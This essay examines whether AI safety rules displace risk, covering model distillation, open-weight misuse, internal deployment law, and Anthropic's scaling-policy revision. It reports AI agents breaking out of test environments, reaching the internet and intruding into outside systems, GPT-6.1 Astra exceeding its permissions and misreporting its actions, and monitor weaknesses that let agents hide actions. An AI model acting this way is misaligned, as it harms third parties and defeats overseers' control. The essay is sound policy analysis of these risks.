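A rival that can't buy access to a model may instead try to copy it through distillation, which means training its own model on the other model's answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this. DeepSeek later wrote that it had not deliberately trained its base model on OpenAI's outputs, although some web pages in its training data contained them. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.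 Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of those exchanges to DeepSeek.

Using a fraudulent account breaches the ban, so it belongs with chip smuggling rather than displacement. The copied model is different because, if its developer publishes the parameters, people can use what it learned from Claude without Anthropic's terms or monitoring. Anthropic argues that such copies may also lack the original's safeguards, which would put h above 1. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this argument, since distillation helps its competitors.

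It is doubtful that regional bans caused the copying. Distillation saves research costs whether or not the original model is for sale in China, and the American companies' terms forbid customers everywhere from using outputs to train competing models. A list of fraudulent accounts can't show that copying increased because of the bans, which is what the causal test requires.

### Misusers and open-weight models

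Safeguards on a closed model may also push people with harmful aims towards open-weight models, which they can run without a company monitoring them. People do misuse open models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported in 2023 that offenders were using openly available image models to make child sexual abuse imagery. In 2025, Ukraine's government computer emergency team described malware that used Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

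These cases show risk in an unconstrained channel, but they don't show that closed models' refusals moved it there. Some offenders may have chosen open models from the start because they were free and private, and never tried anything else. To measure displacement, researchers would have to follow people after a closed model refused them, and no company can do that alone. OpenAI, for example, knows which accounts it has banned but can't see what a banned user did next on their own computer.

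Some misusers keep trying closed models. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into roughly thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The group could have avoided Anthropic's monitoring by using one of the capable open-weight models available from Chinese companies. It presumably chose Claude because Claude was better at the work. Misusers lose more by switching when closed models are further ahead of open ones, though Anthropic's tests of the Amazon technique suggest that open models are good enough for some tasks.

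The two kinds of model can also be complements. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt found that a closed and an open model used together produced insecure code in 43 per cent of attempts, while neither model alone did so in more than 3 per cent. When misusers need both, a stricter closed model makes the open one less useful to them, so d could be negative.

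If misusers do switch to open models, the effect on h is mixed. An open model is usually less capable, which limits the damage. But no one can suspend an account or notice a pattern in the requests, and later improvements in safeguards don't reach copies that people have already downloaded. The evidence so far doesn't clearly pass any of the three tests, so it is too early to say whether safeguards merely drive misuse to open models.

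### How much a small obstacle deters

Many people don't bother with an alternative even when it is easy to reach. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet. The students sought out more sensitive news only when Chen and Yang also encouraged them to, for instance by rewarding them for reading foreign news. China's censorship therefore seems to work partly because most people never feel the need to get around it.

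The age-verification laws also suggest that a modest obstacle can have a large effect. In Louisiana, the most popular site stayed open behind an age check that told it only whether a visitor was an adult. Searches for it fell by about 35 points on Google's scale. The average fall across all the states that Lang and colleagues studied was similar, at about 34 points, even though the site had withdrawn from almost all of the others. The comparison is imperfect because people may keep searching for a site that no longer lets them in. Some visitors in Louisiana may also have been deterred more by the thought of identifying themselves than by the effort.

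People seem to try harder to get around a limit when it takes away something they already use. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts found that when China suddenly blocked Instagram, many Instagram users there started using tools that bypass censorship. Italian developers had likewise been using ChatGPT for months before the ban. The students in Beijing had no such habit, and most people had never tried Fable 5 when it disappeared. A limit that exists before people come to rely on a service may therefore cause less displacement than one that takes the service away.

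But the people whom friction deters may not be the ones who do the most harm. Suppose that a restriction stops 100 users, of whom 80 give up and 20 move to an unrestricted service, so d is 0.2. If those 20 were responsible for 90 per cent of the harm and do just as much after moving, each does 4.5 times as much harm as the average user did before, so h is 4.5. Then d times h is 0.9, and the restriction reduces total harm by only a tenth.

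This generalizes the Phoenix Center's concern about minors, and it applies with more force to AI. A person who wants a model to write a rude poem will probably stop after one refusal, while a criminal group that expects to earn millions from an attack will not. Friction should therefore work best against harms caused by many casual users, such as abusive images of classmates, and worst against harms that need only one determined person.

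## Rules on public release, and risk from internal use

If a rule delays or prevents a model's release, customers can't use it, but the developer's staff still can. In the summer of 2026, AI models caused several serious incidents during testing, where the law requires little of developers. Some people blamed gaps in the law, which is different from claiming that the law shifted risk into testing.

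### Why laws attach to release

A release is easy for a regulator to notice because it happens on a particular day, and customers, journalists, outside researchers and rival companies can examine the model afterwards. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that internal use produces no such signals, so regulators learn only what the company tells them. They trace the emphasis on release to product-safety law, which assumes that a company develops a product before selling it and that the risk comes from customers' use.

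Internal use often has no clear starting date. Engineers may try a model on a few tasks and gradually come to rely on it without anyone deciding to deploy it. They may also keep training it on company code and connecting it to more company systems, so it could be considerably more capable in March than when the safety team assessed it in January.

A developer can test an unreleased model with tools, use it to write code and run experiments, and train a successor on its outputs. Kwon and Casper note that staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, because refusals get in the way of research. An internal model may also have permission to read private code or start training runs, which no customer's chatbot has.

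Such use has been growing quickly. At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI made only modest use of coding agents, AI models that carry out programming tasks on their own. By mid-August, OpenAI reports, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day on them. That would come to about $150,000 over 250 working days. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at the 90th percentile were spending more than $7,000 a day.

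### What the laws require for internal use

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, an early report on the subject from Apollo Research (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), noted that other experts had already described internal deployment as a potential legal loophole. The legal position has since become more complicated because the newer laws mention internal use.

The EU's AI Act applies when a company places a model on the EU market or puts an AI system into service there, and "putting into service" includes a company supplying a system for its own use. The rules for general-purpose models refer only to placing on the market. But one of the Act's recitals, which explain how to read it, treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Companies usually connect their internal models to tools and other software, so Kwon and Casper think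 most models in regular internal use would count as placed on the market.

A company could reply that it is only doing research. The Act exempts research and testing done before a product reaches the market or goes into service, and systems built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that using AI to speed up commercial model development shouldn't qualify as purely scientific, but Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the whole matter as an open question. The argument for coverage is also weaker for a developer whose researchers all work in California, because it depends on the company using the system in the EU.

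The EU's code of practice sets out how developers that sign it will comply with the Act. It requires them to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But they don't have to give the regulator a detailed report on a model's capabilities and test results until they place the model on the market. For a model used only internally, the regulator mainly gets a general description of the developer's safety procedures, and a report if something goes seriously wrong.

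California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have nearly identical provisions on internal use. Both require a large developer to send the state confidential summaries and to review its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively". The developer also decides which changes to a model are big enough to disclose. If it adds a tool one week and trains the model further the next, it could treat each change as minor even though the combined effect is large. The next quarterly summary should reflect the changes, but the state doesn't receive the underlying test data and has no independent way to check the developer's account.

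The two laws differ in how the state might find out about a problem. New York will require large developers to register every two years, which identifies the companies but not the models they use internally. California has no register, but it protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report concerns. It also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous way to report them. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in the RAISE Act.

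Developers may not have to report even a serious incident. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that SB 53's reporting duty covers events such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. A model that breaks into another company's servers without hurting anyone may not fit any of these.

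### The incidents of July 2026

This gap became important in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's August summary, the incident was "primarily driven by a highly capable, internal-only research model". OpenAI was running all the models in the evaluation with reduced safeguards. In an earlier update, OpenAI (2026) said that it had never intended to release the research model and had since deactivated it.

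Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that models had already been exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments before the attack, and that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several of these signs. The company had noticed similar persistence in a model that its staff were using for long tasks. OpenAI wrote in July that earlier models had stopped at the limits of their environment, but this one often looked for a way around them.

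On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and that an outside evaluator's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. In a separate test that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, Claude Mythos 5 had internet access by design and took unauthorised actions online.

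These tests were not strictly internal use, because outside organisations ran them. But SB 53's exemption for evaluation access meant that few legal duties applied to them either.

Both companies found that their own precautions had also been partial. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on staff use of frontier models and on its largest training runs, which it considered the most dangerous, and had not monitored every run that used tools. Anthropic had spent much of the spring improving its security and later admitted that this work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. In September it also acknowledged that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. This is a problem for laws that rely on developers to assess their models before release, because a developer can only report what its tests detect.

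The incidents provide some evidence about h, the relative harm of internal use. OpenAI later tested the safeguards that its public products had in July and concluded that they would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If so, an evaluation with reduced safeguards was more dangerous than similar use of a public product, which would put h above 1 for accidents of this kind. But OpenAI ran these tests itself and had an interest in reassuring its customers.

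Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI attack and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, calls this a mistake. OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

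### What the companies paused

After the incidents, both companies paused some of their work. No government ordered the pauses, so they were not external constraints in the sense used here, but they still show what a developer does when one kind of work stops and others can continue. Several of the pauses involved reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well.

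| Decision | What it stopped | What it left free | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July attack | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet | Runs without such tools | A more limited way of running code returned fairly quickly, and other work resumed case by case |
| OpenAI, announced in August | RL on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks; its largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | The largest run restarted on 28 August |
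| Anthropic, after its July disclosure | Outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly its own; higher-risk RL tasks for several weeks | Other RL training | Cyber evaluations and most RL had resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Less capable models | RL training and internal use resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI, late September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Further work on the underlying model | The release of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

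OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the two-week pause as covering models "intended for deployment". The prototype behind the Hugging Face attack was not intended for deployment, so such a pause would not have covered it. OpenAI dealt with research models through other measures, including much wider monitoring and stricter isolation of the computers on which models run code. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

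A partial pause can also shift work. Fortune reports that the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached its highest recorded level in mid-August, when the largest RL run was still on hold. The two-activity model would predict this, since a postponed run frees chips for other things. But agents had been making experiments easier to run all year, so the record might have been set without the pause. If the pause did contribute, the extra experiments were probably less dangerous than the postponed run, because OpenAI says it was doing smaller-scale work under stricter controls.

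Staff and computing can also move to safer work. In the spring, before its incidents came to light, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new features. When activity moves to work that makes models safer, h is negative, and the displacement adds to the benefit of the pause.

OpenAI's September pause came after an agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days and was broader than the one in August because it also covered internal use. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, and the agents found previously unknown flaws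 that let them reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and restricted internet access before it resumed training.

The monitoring of internal models still had problems. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

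### The model OpenAI did not release

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a developer withholding a model from the public over safety concerns. OpenAI had planned to add it to ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October, but in internal tests the model exceeded its permissions and reported its own actions less accurately than its predecessor did. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, in September.

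The decision applied only to the public release. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI planned to keep refining the underlying model, which could help shape later versions of GPT-6. Jain said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. A model might therefore fail that bar and still be acceptable for internal work, where a tendency to exceed its permissions could do more damage.

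Shelving the model also meant that SB 53 never required a public report on it. Outsiders can learn something about a released model's earlier internal use from such a report, though possibly not much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a section on internal deployment that is less than a page long.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after it announced that it had shelved the earlier version. According to InfoCity's Russian-language report *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), Astra is the company's first public model rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development. That ability is useful to OpenAI's own researchers whether or not anyone else can buy the model.

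### Whether rules on release moved the risk

Kwon and Casper warn that if oversight concentrates on releases, the most capable models may stay inside companies, where oversight is weakest. This is a prediction of displacement, and the events of 2026 are the first real chance to test it.

There is little sign that rules on release reduced releases, which is the first test of whether they displaced risk. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, while SB 53 was in force. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes a "heated battle" between OpenAI and Anthropic for business customers, which gives both a strong reason to release their best models. OpenAI did withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, but attributed the decision to the model's behaviour and the company's own standards.

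Internal use clearly rose, so the second test is easier to pass. Commercial and research motives seem sufficient to explain the growth, though it could look like an effect of SB 53 because the figures on researchers' spending begin in the month the law took effect. Coding agents improved greatly in the same months, and a researcher who can hand several days' work to an agent will do so under any law. Kwon and Casper themselves stress how much a company gains by automating scarce expertise.

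One could object that OpenAI's remark about its prototype doesn't explain why the company never intended to release it. A company that expects trouble with regulators might build more models only for its own use. That would be more plausible under a licensing system than under SB 53, and companies have always built experimental models that they don't sell.

Rules on release could also have increased risk by encouraging more tests. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish the results of its safety assessments when it releases a model. Cyber evaluations can be dangerous because evaluators remove safeguards and, as Anthropic notes, run the tests many thousands of times in conditions that reward persistence. If the law led companies to run more of these tests, it could have contributed to the July incidents even if no company was trying to avoid the law. However, both companies were publishing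 results from such tests before SB 53 took effect.

The July incidents therefore show that a lightly regulated stage of development carries serious risk, but they are not good evidence of displacement and give legislators no reason to relax the rules on release.

A stricter law could still produce the effect that Kwon and Casper predict. That is less likely if internal use and release are complements, and there is some sign that they are. InfoCity reports that OpenAI's staff use GPT-6.2 Sol, which the company also sells, as their standard model. A developer that couldn't sell such a model might not build it.

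### What withholding a release still prevents

Keeping a model from the public can prevent a lot of harm, even if the company still uses it internally. If GPT-6.1 Astra had been released, millions of people might have used it, including some who wanted help with a crime. It might also have exceeded its permissions in thousands of businesses with no security team to notice.

The rule about d and h gives a rough idea of how harmful internal use would have to be to outweigh this. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a release would have led to 1,000 units of use a day. Withholding the model frees some chips, and the company's own use rises by 20 units a day. The displacement rate, d, is 0.02, so total harm rises only if a unit of internal use does more than 50 times as much harm as a unit of public use. Internal use that would have happened anyway doesn't count toward d.

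For deliberate misuse by outsiders, h is probably far below 1, so withholding a model almost certainly helps. For accidents in which a model exceeds its permissions, h could be well above 1, because internal models may have fewer safeguards and more access to important systems. Whether h could reach 50 is unclear.

The calculation leaves out effects that build up over time. A withheld model can help create its successor, so some of the harm might arrive later through another model. Outside researchers also lose the chance to find faults that the company missed. But internal use can reveal faults before they reach customers. OpenAI discovered GPT-6.1 Astra's problems in its own tests, and a rule that discouraged all use before release would have made such problems harder to find.

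### Which figures would decide the matter

The most useful evidence would be a monthly record of how much computing each developer devotes to internal use of each model, starting before a rule on release takes effect. If internal use grew much faster at covered developers than at others after the rule took effect, displacement would be a plausible explanation.

The date staff first used a model would also help show whether a developer is avoiding a release rule. If it is, the gap between that date and the public release should grow, or its best internal model should pull further ahead of its best public one. Neither would be conclusive, since a developer might also delay a release because it had found a fault. Records written at the time, explaining why it delayed or cancelled a release, could help distinguish the two explanations.

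To estimate h, researchers would need to know the number of incidents per unit of use, inside and outside the company, and how much internal use involves reduced safeguards or access to sensitive systems. The figure of more than 100 notified organisations can't be turned into a rate without the number of runs the agents made.

Companies already hold most of this information and are publishing some of it. OpenAI has published its researchers' spending on agents, and Anthropic describes its monitoring of internal agents in its Risk Reports. SB 53's confidential summaries are less useful here because they cover assessments of catastrophic risk, not the amount of use. In its post on agent use, OpenAI says that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress towards AI that improves itself. Such a requirement would provide part of the missing information, but showing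 that a rule on release caused a change would also require figures from before the rule took effect.

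## Pressure on risk assessments and on the rules themselves

Developers produce most of the evidence on how dangerous their models are, and some safety rules depend on that evidence. If a developer must stop once a model reaches a certain capability level, it has a motive to find that the model hasn't reached that level and a motive to get the rule changed. Either way, it can escape the constraint without moving any activity to an unconstrained channel.

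The best-documented case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied a pause in development to what the company's models could do. Anthropic imposed this policy on itself and could rewrite it, so it serves only as a comparison for external constraints.

### A pause that depended on a measurement

Anthropic first published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. In the second version (2024), it called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless it had adequate safeguards. Anthropic set thresholds for several dangerous capabilities and described the safeguards each would require. It said it would pause if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready.

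Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and that these frameworks became a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

A model reached one threshold, "AI R&D-4", if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. No single test can establish this. Someone has to choose the tasks, decide how hard to try to get the model's best performance, and interpret the results. After the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, which can make the model look less capable than it is. Anthropic considered the resulting risk minimal, and there is no sign that anyone left the techniques out on purpose.

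On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that confidently ruling out the threshold was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, although the policy did not require one for models below the threshold. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which contains no general commitment to pause.

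### The cost of declaring a threshold crossed

In a post published the same day as the revision, Holden Karnofsky, who led it, explained that there seemed to be "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that its safeguards were on track. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have obliged the company to slow down or stop, which would have set it back badly and, in his view, done the public little good. He didn't think, however, that Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls.

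His account is good evidence that the motive existed, since he worked on these decisions and the admission does not flatter his employer. But he was also arguing for dropping the pause, so he had a reason to stress its drawbacks. Outsiders cannot check his claim that the judgments were reasonable, because they lack the internal evidence behind them. The case therefore shows that the assessments were under pressure, but it does not show that the pressure distorted a result.

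The pressure on a risk assessment grows with the consequences of its result. Suppose, using an invented figure, that a company expects to lose $500 million if it keeps quiet about a model that has crossed a threshold and the truth comes out. If the company cared only about money and thought its model had crossed with probability p, it would declare the threshold crossed when p × $500 million exceeded the cost of declaring. Raising that cost would therefore mean the company had to be more confident of a crossing before it declared one.

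| What a declaration requires | Cost of declaring | Company declares if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Extra safeguards | $50 million | 10 per cent |
| A short pause | $400 million | 80 per cent |
| A long pause | $600 million | Never |

The rule that looks strictest produces no declarations. Few people at a safety-minded company would deliberately avoid making one, but someone who has to interpret ambiguous results can set a higher standard of proof without noticing.

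Two declarations fit this pattern. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, because it could no longer make a good case that its newest model posed little risk of helping people make chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky writes that nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic had made the declaration on weak evidence, when the required safeguards were within reach. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, announced that Astra was the first model the company had placed at its "Critical" level for cyberattacks. The declaration required stronger safeguards, and OpenAI began releasing the model the same month. Neither company had to accept a pause of unknown length, the consequence Karnofsky thought would distort risk assessments.

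### Work drawn to the named safeguards

The policy also affected which safety work Anthropic did. Karnofsky credits it with the company's defences against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Strong defences against requests for help with biological weapons required cooperation from many teams with other priorities. Researchers had to build classifiers, engineers had to fit them into products, and other staff had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests were blocked. Because the policy made robustness a stated company goal, one official could push for it in all these decisions. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached the same level of robustness without something very much like the policy, though he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

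He is more doubtful about security. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how much data can leave its systems, which make it harder to steal a model's parameters. Karnofsky thinks these limits were a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected less glamorous work that protects against many kinds of attack. The multitask model predicts this kind of neglect when an employer rewards only some tasks. Here the neglected work would itself be safety work, so a company could meet its standard and still be less secure overall than if it had spread its effort more widely, though Karnofsky doesn't claim that this happened.

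Anthropic also narrowed the security standard by revising a footnote on 14 May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3. The standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill to steal a model themselves. Previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor. Karnofsky thinks protecting against sophisticated employees would have been unrealistic in the time available, and that staff had disagreed about whether the standard required it. Even if he is right, an outside regulator would probably have asked Anthropic to justify the change more fully.

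Karnofsky concludes that public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. The jailbreak goal turned out to be achievable, so people worked on it. The next level of safeguards would have required protecting models from theft by the most capable states, and he saw no plausible way to do that in time without something like a pause. That gave people more reason to argue about whether the threshold applied. Plants responded similarly to the Canadian air standards, cleaning up where equipment was cheap and cutting production where it was expensive.

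### Why Anthropic gave up the pause

Distorted assessments were one reason for version 3.0. Anthropic also argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that overall risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but seems likely enough to prepare for.

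This is a claim about leakage between companies. A pause would backfire only if rivals replaced much of the lost activity and did so more dangerously, so that d × h was above 1. Anthropic doesn't estimate either number. Rivals already moving as fast as they can may have little room to speed up, as in the race model where a free developer wins alone without becoming more reckless. But Karnofsky thinks that under present conditions a lone pause would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit staff.

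The argument that one company's pause makes no difference is much stronger for misuse than for accidents in which a company loses control of its own model. If a criminal can get the same help from another company's model, withdrawing one model prevents very little misuse. A pause can do more to prevent accidents. Suppose three developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance per year of causing a disaster by losing control of a model. The chance of at least one such disaster in a year is about 5.9 per cent. If one developer pauses, it falls to about 4.0 per cent, unless the pause makes the other two more dangerous.

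Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections, but it now only recommends protection against theft by states. It also replaced the two AI research thresholds with one close to the higher of the two, so it no longer has to make a case for a model's safety just because the model could do an entry-level researcher's job.

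In place of the pause, Anthropic promised Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger of its models, including some that only its staff use. The roadmap lists public goals that are not hard commitments. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met one goal in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find jailbreaks and comparing it with the outside researchers it pays to look for them. This suggests that goals can motivate work without the threat of a pause, although Anthropic chose the goal, set the date and judged the result.

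### How outsiders judged the change

Williams and Freund write that they first reacted rather negatively, worrying that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks and that other companies would weaken their commitments without adding any transparency. A real pause would also have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, but releasing a new product with a report that admits high risk would not.

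They came to a more favourable view by comparing Anthropic's options. Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, kept the promise and later used an exception in the policy, or dropped the promise openly and published more information. They consider the third option the best. Relying on the exception would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot, and they had already thought a pause unlikely. They still criticise Anthropic for largely judging its own work, and argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation.

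Other critics were angrier, mainly about broken trust. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where much of this debate took place, recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an earlier exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, called it "very clear" when the company would pause and dismissed a critic who doubted it. Hubinger later said he had meant only that the lines were clear, not that they could never change.

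Habryka and Mowshowitz both accept that leaving an unworkable promise in place would have been worse. They object that people had relied on it, including some who had worked at Anthropic or supported it partly because they believed the company would stop if it had to. Karnofsky replies that he always expected a first attempt to change a great deal, and that he has seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom. They disagree partly about the word "commitment". The policy had always allowed revisions, so Anthropic could formally release itself from the promise, but its staff had often spoken as though it could not.

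Mowshowitz predicted that Anthropic would go ahead with its models in almost any circumstances, and promised to admit his mistake if it ever paused for long at real cost. In November 2026, the company paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. No threshold required it to do so. Anthropic can therefore still pause after dropping the commitment, but outsiders cannot count on it to do so again.

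### Exceptions for what competitors do

The exception Williams and Freund mention is a competitor clause, which lets a company relax its safeguards if rivals don't match them. Anthropic's first version applied only in an extreme emergency, such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic broadened it in 2024, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted clauses of their own.

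| Policy | What rivals' behaviour changes | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | It might lower its safeguards if a rival passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent ones | Acknowledge the overall risk; press the US government to regulate |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | It must delay for safety if it is clearly ahead, or if all relevant rivals have strong safeguards that it doesn't match | The board and an outside trust approve any decision to proceed that relies heavily on rivals' risks |
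| OpenAI, 2025 | It may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm the change; announce the adjustment; check that overall risk doesn't rise meaningfully; stay more protective |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones | None stated in the clause |

OpenAI set the most detailed conditions for using its clause, but the company decides whether it has met them. Fortune (2025) reports that critics of the updated framework singled out the clause. The clause's trigger is at least fairly easy to verify, because a release is public. Anthropic's 2024 clause could apply when a rival was about to pass a threshold, which might require guessing about models that only the rival's staff had seen.

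In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind recommended certain measures for the whole industry because they would do society much less good if only one company adopted them. Anthropic made a similar argument a year later.

The new version of Anthropic's policy makes any duty to delay depend on rivals' behaviour, whereas the usual clause treats that behaviour as grounds for an exception to a general duty. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes clear that the company remains free to pause in other cases. But if a less careful rival is close behind, neither duty in the table applies. A company that wants to proceed therefore no longer needs to find that its model is below a threshold, but it does have a motive to find that a competitor is close. Requiring approval from the board and the trust is a sensible protection against this, although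 both are part of Anthropic's own governance.

These clauses could reinforce one another. If one company lowers its safeguards to just above those of a careless rival, a third can cite both to justify lowering its own. An external rule that covers all of them removes this excuse, but if it covers only some, those companies can make the same argument to legislators.

### How much carries over to external rules

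A false assessment should cost a company more under an external rule, because the company can't rewrite a statute on its own and can face penalties for misleading the state. An honest assessment may also cost more if the law imposes a long delay. In the table of declarations above, no standard of proof would justify a $600 million pause when the expected loss is $500 million, but a fine that raised that loss to $2 billion would lower the standard to 30 per cent. The fine would have this effect only if someone else had a reasonable chance of discovering that an assessment was false.

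SB 53 avoids much of the pressure Karnofsky describes because its duties depend on training compute, revenue and release, which are easier to verify than capability. However, developers must follow safety frameworks they write themselves, which gives them a legal reason to promise less.

OpenAI and Anthropic now keep separate documents for legal compliance. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules, while its older Preparedness Framework still includes internal practices that go beyond them. Anthropic likewise wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its main policy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that companies will give the state one document and keep another "for real". Anthropic gives a more innocent explanation in its policy, which is that laws define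 terms such as catastrophic risk in their own ways. The separation would be a problem if companies gradually moved their more demanding promises out of the document that a court can enforce.

SB 53 probably did not cause Anthropic to drop its pause commitment. Although Version 3.0 took effect less than two months after the law did, Karnofsky had begun pushing for the change in February 2025, seven months before Governor Newsom signed the law.

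### Money and pre-emption

A developer that dislikes an external rule can try to change who writes it. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped back Leading the Future, a new network of political committees that favors one national framework for AI instead of separate state laws. It began with more than $100 million in pledges and reported raising about $125 million by the end of the year. Meta set up its own political committees and had committed about $65 million by early 2026. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

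Leading the Future first targeted Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Campaigning against a law's sponsor can discourage legislators in other states too, even if the law survives.

Supporters of pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, also worked through Congress. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act was law yet, so supporters were responding to rules that states might pass. President Trump's December 2025 order and the FRONTIER Act are later attempts to achieve similar ends by other means.

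New York weakened the RAISE Act before it took effect. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, but kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

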